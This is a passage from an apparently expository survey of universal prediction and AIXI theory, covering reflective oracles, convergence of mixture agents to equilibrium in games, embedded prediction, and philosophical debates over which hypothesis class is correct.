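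As a corollary, no program can use a reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. If one could, it could also compute the answers of this limit-computable oracle. A program could then compute the oracle's answer about itself and reliably do the opposite.

### A class that contains its own agents

For a fixed reflective oracle $O$, the *reflective class* consists of all environments that a program with access to $O$ can generate, with $O$ filling in any missing probability as above. It includes every computable environment.

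Leike and colleagues show that the class contains its own mixture. If the weights are lower semicomputable, a program with access to $O$ can produce increasing lower bounds on the mixture's forecasts, and the oracle completes these bounds to a measure. This measure belongs to the class and dominates every member.

In the earlier classes, a predictor's bad sequence prevented this. Consider an environment that queries $O$ on whether the mixture's probability of a 1 exceeds 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Whenever the forecast is above or below 1/2, the environment outputs the less probable symbol with certainty, so the forecast is off by more than 1/2. But the environment is in the class and the mixture dominates it, so with probability 1 such errors occur only finitely many times. From some point on, the forecast must be exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer must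 be random. The environment then behaves more and more like a fair coin, which the mixture predicts correctly.

The mixture would still fail to predict a sequence constructed by always breaking ties in the same way. Hutter's fourth result is that no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. If $O$ is limit-computable, the mixture is too, so the reflective class must leave out some limit-computable environments.

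The class also contains the optimal policies. Suppose an agent has two actions, and that the best achievable future rewards after them are $V_1$ and $V_2$. A program with access to $O$ can compute both values to any accuracy, but it might never find out which is larger, since they could be equal. So we write a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_1-V_2+1}{2}$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. With $V_1=0.7$ and $V_2=0.5$ the probability is 0.6, and the oracle must answer 1, which stands for the first action. If the values are equal, it may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. The resulting policy never takes an inferior action and never has to recognise a tie.

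Applying this to the mixture gives a mixture agent that a program with access to $O$ can run. Any environment made up of a computable game and other such agents is therefore in the reflective class and has positive weight in the mixture. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but they are typically not computable with $O$, which is how the class avoids the contradiction in matching pennies.

The solution assumes that all the agents use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, because the third rule leaves some answers open, and an agent that uses one of them is not guaranteed to cover an agent that uses another. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the oracle selects a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about each other. Part of the difficulty of mutual prediction therefore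 lies in choosing a shared oracle.

### Convergence to equilibrium

How well these agents play depends on what they know about the game and about each other.

Leike and colleagues show that if each agent knows the game and all the other policies, mutually optimal policies exist and are computable with $O$. These policies form a Nash equilibrium and remain optimal even after histories that never occur in play. If the game is computable, the policies are limit-computable.

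If the agents know which repeated game they are playing but have to learn each other's strategies, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem should apply. Leike and colleagues concluded this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that paper did not fully formulate or prove it. They prove it for a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and, for each reasonable prior over the class, a best response to it.

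Wyeth and colleagues use the distinction between absolute continuity and dominance to define two versions of the grain of truth property. The weaker version requires that the process an agent actually faces be absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's mixture, and that the class contain some best response to the mixture. This suffices for convergence to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. The stronger version requires the actual environment to be in the class with positive weight, which implies dominance. They use this version for games that the agents don't know in advance.

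In an unknown game, mixture agents may never reach an equilibrium even if they have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents with dogmatic priors play matching pennies. The first agent repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second 1/3. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and the second could do so by playing tails, tails, heads. Each agent predicts the other perfectly, but it also assigns a high probability to getting zero reward forever if it changes its behavior, so neither changes.

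When agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1, for every computable game and every $\varepsilon>0$. The agents don't need to know the game or even that other agents exist. Their policies are limit-computable.

This theorem gives no rate of convergence. It covers only the histories that occur, since the agents never learn how the others would react to moves that nobody makes. It also measures success by what is still possible from the current position, so two agents that have permanently ruined their prospects count as being in equilibrium.

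### One mixture over actions and percepts

In AIXI's hypotheses, the agent's actions are inputs from outside, so no hypothesis describes a world whose own laws produce them. In item 6.b of his 2009 list, Hutter suggested instead treating the actions as random too and predicting them together with the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct approach, which they call *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Its class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures over sequences of alternating actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the history and uses the mixture to predict the next percept.

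When a mixture's hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its environment, those actions become evidence about the environment. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and gets reward 1 whatever it does. Under the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and always gets reward 0. Going left raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so the joint mixture predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after left and 0.1 after right. An ordinary mixture over environments gives probability 1/2 in both cases. An agent using the joint mixture goes left because doing so is evidence of a higher reward, even though the action doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

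Joint AIXI is also outside its own class, because its actions come from a computation that is harder than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what the joint mixture learns when the actions can be any sequence. Their test case is an environment that returns each action as the next percept. An ordinary mixture gives this environment some weight $w$, so it gives the correct percepts a total probability of at least $w$ for every sequence of actions. For the joint mixture, this is the problem of the copied bits, with the actions as the free bits. The negative result of Lattimore and colleagues therefore applies, and for some sequence of actions the joint mixture's total probability for the correct percepts tends to zero.

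As with the copied bits, normalisation fixes this for deterministic environments whose percepts never stop, but whether it does for random environments is an open question. The failure without normalisation may not matter in practice, because it needs a specially constructed sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

They consider the reflective version of AIXI a better solution. Its actions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the actions no longer have to count as adversarial. An ordinary program can also approximate it in the limit, which has been shown for AIXI itself only when small errors in the choice of action are allowed. They think its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about self-improving agents.

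### Classes of universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis is a *universe* that describes how the agent's actions and percepts arise together. The class includes all computable universes, and the oracle extends it to universes that contain agents of the same kind. The agent is then uncertain about its own future behavior as well as the rest of the world, and its class contains the universe it lives in.

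The earlier *Self-AIXI*, by Catt and colleagues (2023), also predicts its own actions. The difference is that it keeps separate, independent hypotheses about its policy and its environment, whereas in a universe the two can be correlated, for example because two agents run the same program. Wyeth and colleagues use the reflective oracle to give an agent like Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

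The prior makes such correlations likely because it gives more weight to universes with short descriptions. One program can serve for two similar agents, so a universe containing them has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

This can change how the agents play. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose an agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, whichever choice it makes. It then expects $3q$ from cooperating and $q+4(1-q)=4-3q$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above 2/3. An agent whose hypotheses treat its action as an outside input regards the opponent's choice as fixed. Defecting earns one point more whatever the opponent chooses, so this agent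 defects even against an exact copy of itself.

Philosophers disagree about which of these two agents is rational. The first follows *evidential decision theory* and chooses the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. The second follows *causal decision theory* and considers only what an action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend evidential decision theory for agents that are part of the world they predict.

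If their class has a grain of truth, these agents converge to a different kind of equilibrium, an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects may never learn whether its opponent would have cooperated if the agent had.

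## Arguments for treating one class as the right one

The theorems so far rule out some classes but leave many possible. Several authors still think one class is right, either the computable measures or Levin's slightly larger class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. They argue from what the world can be like or from what a forecaster can do.

### Is every process in the world computable?

The most direct argument for a class is that it contains the true measure. Hutter considers the class of computable measures large enough in practice, because finding a physical system outside it would overturn the Church-Turing thesis. Rathmanner and Hutter add that every known physical system is computable. Computable here means that the probabilities can be computed, even if the outcomes cannot. For example, if an experiment produces a fair random bit each time, then with probability 1 no program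 prints the resulting infinite sequence, but the measure it is drawn from is trivial to compute.

The Church-Turing thesis originally meant that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following fixed rules. The argument needs a stronger, physical version, that a Turing machine can also simulate any process in nature. A natural process that no program can simulate would refute the physical thesis, but not necessarily the original one. Sterkenburg finds the physical thesis hard to evaluate. Ryabko grants that the computable measures capture, in a sense, every regularity one can encounter. But he thinks predicting all computable measures is the ultimate goal only if one accepts the philosophical premise that all probabilities in the world are computable.

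Observation alone can't refute this premise, because every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence. Data could still favor an uncomputable hypothesis over the computable ones. Suppose a natural object emits bits that we suspect are the halting sequence, whose $n$-th symbol shows whether the $n$-th program halts. The Solomonoff-Levin mixture $M$ loses at most about $2\log n$ bits on the first $n$ symbols of that sequence. A million correct symbols would therefore shift the odds in favor of our suspicion, relative to $M$, by at most about 40 bits plus smaller terms. That could persuade someone who gave the suspicion some weight at the start, but someone who uses $M$ gave it none, so no amount of data would lead them to adopt it.

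The evidence for the premise is therefore indirect, consisting mainly of the success of physical theories whose predictions we can compute. It is also somewhat biased, since scientists could hardly test a theory whose predictions nobody could compute.

Continuous quantities raise a more ordinary doubt. There are only countably many programs, so almost every number between 0 and 1 is uncomputable, and the bias of a real coin could easily be such a number. The premise would then be false, but this would do little harm. Hutter shows that for every measure $\mu$, computable or not, and every computable predictor $\rho$,

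$$D_n(\mu,M)\ \le\ D_n(\mu,\rho)+K(\rho)$$

bits, apart from a constant. Laplace's rule is computable and loses at most 20 bits on a million tosses of any coin. If a 100-bit program describes the rule, $M$ loses at most about 120 bits on the same tosses, whatever the bias. More generally, if some computable predictor's average loss vanishes on a source, so does that of $M$.

The true measure can therefore lie outside the class without much harm, provided that some computable predictor does well on data drawn from it. Assuming that such a predictor exists is weaker than assuming that the world is computable.

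The assumption that the world is computable, even if true, supports the class of computable measures rather than Levin's. Sterkenburg argues that once we stop requiring the predictor to be computable, we might as well mix over the computable measures alone. The forecasts then sum to one, and the assumption about the data is more natural. The best interpretation he finds for Levin's class is that a machine with random input generates the data, which means that the data might stop. Some authors have read the missing probability as the chance that the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that if binary sequences can represent any prediction problem, they should be able to represent the end of the universe too. A program can list the members of Levin's class, which is a technical advantage but not evidence that the data come from one of them.

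### Competing with every method

People can presumably design only computable prediction methods, even though nature may not be limited to what programs can compute. This assumption requires only the original Church-Turing thesis. Sterkenburg therefore considers aiming for universal optimality instead of universal reliability, with the class of all computable prediction methods.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. He accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, since that depends on the data, but tried to show that it succeeds if success is possible at all. His method predicts that the frequency observed so far will continue, which works whenever the frequency converges. But on 010101… its forecast converges to 1/2, although a simple rule predicts every symbol. A mixture over all computable predictors avoids this weakness, because on every sequence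 its total log loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant.

This guarantee applies to the total loss, not to individual forecasts. Sterkenburg explains that the mixture's forecasts need not converge to the correct symbols, even when some computable predictor's forecasts do. Even two versions of $M$, which dominate each other, can have forecasts that don't converge to the same values on some sequences.

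A more basic problem is that this mixture is not computable, so it isn't one of the methods we started with. Levin's class contains $M$, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a prediction method has to produce forecasts and those of $M$ are only limit-computable. As we saw, no limit-computable method matches all the others.

We can therefore say only that $M$ is optimal among the methods that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures. Sterkenburg doubts that this class naturally describes the methods available to anyone, and he concludes in his thesis that Solomonoff's proposal can't be interpreted as a universal prediction method.

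One could reply that $M$ is still the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, since it detects every computable pattern and is not far from computable. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call it unsatisfactory with respect to both. If both conditions are requirements, then no universal method exists.

The reflective class contains its own universal predictor. But the class consists of the methods available to someone with a particular imaginary oracle, so it doesn't describe what real forecasters can do either.

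Despite these objections, the regret bound still holds whether or not anyone can run $M$, which makes $M$ a meaningful benchmark. But any predictor we can run does worse than $M$ on some sequence, by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the data. The optimality of $M$ therefore doesn't carry over to any method we could use in its place.

### Theories that arrive after the data

As the example of Mercury's orbit showed, a large class reduces the need to add theories later, and a universal class would remove it. The example also raises the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers were already certain of the drift when Einstein explained it in 1915, and if a forecaster already gives an observation probability 1, conditioning on it leaves every theory's probability unchanged. So it seems the drift could not confirm general relativity, although physicists regarded it as strong support.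 A related problem is how much weight to give a theory that someone invented after seeing the data, perhaps to fit them.

According to Hutter, the universal class with weights $2^{-K}$ formally solves both problems. A theory $H$ had weight $2^{-K(H)}$ all along, even if nobody had thought of it. To find out how well the old data support $H$, we multiply this weight by the probability $H$ assigns to the data and compare the product with those of rival theories.

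The weights also penalise theories that merely fit the data. Suppose the old data are 1,000 bits long. A theory that stores them bit by bit needs a description of about 1,000 bits and gives the data probability 1. The product of its weight and that probability is about $2^{-1000}$, roughly the same as for a fair coin. A theory with a 200-bit description that gives the data probability $2^{-300}$ has a product of $2^{-500}$. A theory that stores the data in compressed form can match this product, but its description contains the 200-bit theory, plus another 300 bits to specify what happened.

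The claim is correct for $M$, because every theory that a program can express as a probability distribution is in the class from the start. But any fixed class that contained general relativity would also have given it a weight before anyone studied Mercury, so the argument favors large classes in general rather than this one specifically.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that real forecasters can consider only part of the class at any time. They propose giving each new theory its universal weight when someone thinks of it, then using the old data as if the theory had been there from the beginning. The weights of all possible theories sum to at most one, so adding a theory never requires reducing the weights of the old ones. This is an advantage over weights chosen only for the theories already under consideration.

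However, no program can compute $K(H)$. A physicist who has found one description of a theory usually can't show that it is the shortest, and so knows only a lower bound on the theory's weight. If someone later finds a description that is 30 bits shorter, the bound rises by a factor of about a billion without any new data.

The weights also depend on the universal machine. General relativity might have a very short code on a machine designed after 1915, so we would have to choose the machine without looking at the evidence. Hutter suggests two ways to include background knowledge, and the first can count the same data twice. It gives the machine this knowledge as an extra input, so that a theory's weight depends on how briefly we can describe it given what we already know. If the extra input contains the old data, a theory that simply copies them has a very short description, and using the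 same data again as evidence would then reward the copy. The second way puts the background knowledge at the beginning of the sequence, so the old data count only once.

No program can fully follow Rathmanner and Hutter's proposal. A program that keeps adding theories to its mixture is still a single computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. The correct theory of that sequence is in the universal class, but the program never comes to rely on it.

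### Approximations that never agree

People often object that $M$ is uncomputable and that it depends on the choice of universal machine. Solomonoff answered the first objection by saying that $M$ can serve as a "gold standard" that practical methods approximate. The usual answer to the second is that the choice stops mattering in the long run. If a computable measure generates the data, the forecasts of every version of $M$ converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other.

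In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these two answers conflict, because computable approximations to $M$ do not always converge to each other. A simple construction shows how this can happen. Let $\rho$ be a computable approximation to $M$, and let $z$ be its bad sequence. Now define

$$M'=\tfrac12M+\tfrac12\delta_z,\qquad \rho'=\tfrac12\rho+\tfrac12\delta_z,$$

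where $\delta_z$ is the measure that always produces $z$. Since $\delta_z$ is already in Levin's class, $M'$ is just another version of $M$, with a different universal machine. For every string, $\rho'$ is at least as close to $M'$ as $\rho$ is to $M$.

On the sequence $z$, the forecasts of $M$ and $M'$ both converge to the correct symbols. But after ten symbols, the approximation $\rho'$ of $M'$ always gives the correct next symbol a probability above 0.999, while the approximation $\rho$ of $M$ never gives it more than 1/2. Running the approximation of $M$ for longer as more data arrive doesn't help, because the forecasts are still computable if a program decides when to stop.

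Neth considers the reply that approximations are only tools for finding out what the ideal recommends, so it is enough that the ideals agree. But anyone making a forecast must use an approximation, and in this example the approximations disagree forever. The dilemma does not affect subjective Bayesians, who take a prior to express one person's beliefs and never claimed that only one prior was correct.

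Before Neth's paper, Hutter had given a reply that doesn't depend on the infinite future. He concedes that forecasts from short sequences can be arbitrary, but suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data. The resulting long sequence should make the forecasts less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines. For example, if each of two machines can imitate the other with 1,000 extra bits of program, the total losses of the two versions of $M$ differ by at most 1,000 bits on any data.

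Part of this still holds when we limit the running time. If the second machine has enough extra time to simulate the first, its approximation loses at most 1,000 bits more than the first machine's. But the same guarantee in the other direction would require the first machine to have more time than the second.

The reply also requires some way to tell which machines are reasonable. Sterkenburg suspects that an argument for a particular machine is an argument for a particular inductive bias, a tendency to favor some patterns over others. He also doubts that approximating $M$ is useful advice, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation on some machine. We can design a universal machine whose first, crude approximation contains only that predictor. All versions of $M$ mix over the same class, but an approximation covers only part of it, and the machine determines which part.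 In his view, the advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

### Any class we can define leaves something out

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that for any formally defined class, we can define a larger one. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to find a class that covers every conceivable process.

Some measures can be defined in the language of arithmetic, using statements about whole numbers with addition, multiplication, "for all" and "there is". The class of all such measures is far larger than the class of computable measures, and includes the limit-computable measures and those that programs can compute with much stronger oracles. It is still countable, because there are only countably many definitions, so some mixture dominates all its members.

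We cannot define such a mixture in the language of arithmetic. If we could, a slightly longer definition would describe the mixture's bad sequence, so the class would contain a measure that the mixture fails to dominate. We can define the mixture in the richer language of set theory, which can express whether a statement of arithmetic is true. But in set theory we can also define its bad sequence, and adding this sequence gives a larger class. Similarly, to define a mixture over all measures that set theory can define, we need a still richer language.

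We can't avoid this problem by mixing over all measures definable in any language. If "definable in any language" had a precise meaning, we could use it to define a mixture over the class, and then a sequence that the mixture predicts badly. That sequence would be definable, but the mixture would not cover it.

Hutter would presumably reply that these larger classes are irrelevant, since he regards the computable measures as the largest class that matters from a computational point of view. The regret bound supports this view, because no computable predictor does better than $M$ by more than a constant, even if the data come from a process that only set theory can define. Only someone with access to uncomputable forecasts could benefit from the larger classes.

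But $M$ makes uncomputable forecasts. If we allow these in the ideal predictor, we need another reason to stop at Levin's class. Sterkenburg asks why, if we accept the normalised version of $M$, which is limit-computable, we shouldn't mix over all limit-computable measures. One answer is that a program can approximate the forecasts of $M$ in the limit, but not those of a predictor that dominates every limit-computable measure. This is a good reason not to mix over all limit-computable measures, but it doesn't single out Levin's class, because, as we saw, we can enlarge that class and still approximate the mixture.

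### The average over all possible data

*No-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule out universal learning. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets. For example, on the eight binary strings of length three, a rule that always predicts 0 makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions, and so does a rule that starts with 0 and then repeats the last symbol. Every other deterministic rule also makes 12 mistakes, because after any history, half of the strings with that history continue with a 0 and half with a 1.

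An average over strings needs a measure, and giving all strings equal weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin generates the data. Under this assumption, the past contains no information about the future, so no predictor can learn from it. Rathmanner and Hutter reject the assumption as absurd for the real world. They point out that after seeing only black ravens, nobody thinks the next one is as likely to be white or red as black.

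Hutter proposes spreading probability evenly over the inputs to a universal machine instead of over its outputs, which gives the distribution $M$. The uniform measure over outputs gives a string of 1,000 zeros probability $2^{-1000}$. If a 30-bit program prints zeros forever, $M$ gives that string probability at least $2^{-30}$. Under $M$, simple patterns tend to continue and learning is possible.

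This answers the objection from the theorems, but it replaces one assumption with another. If we feed coin flips into a less powerful machine, we also get a measure under which some patterns are more likely than others, and a learner that knows this measure does well on average. Rathmanner and Hutter recognise that justifying such assumptions by their past success is circular, because that inference is itself inductive. In their view, Solomonoff's method has the advantage of assuming only that the world has some structure, without specifying what kind. But a computable predictor must be able to exploit that structure, so the argument still depends on whether the world has structure of this kind.

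The regret bound, by contrast, needs no measure over problems, because it holds for every string. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because every computable predictor does about as badly as a fair coin on most strings, so $M$ can match them all without predicting well. Sterkenburg notes that the theorems depend on how we define success, and that weak enough definitions allow a free lunch. He still thinks their basic lesson applies to every method people can run, because each has a bias that suits some data and not others. He considers it more useful to study that bias than to try to approximate a universal predictor.
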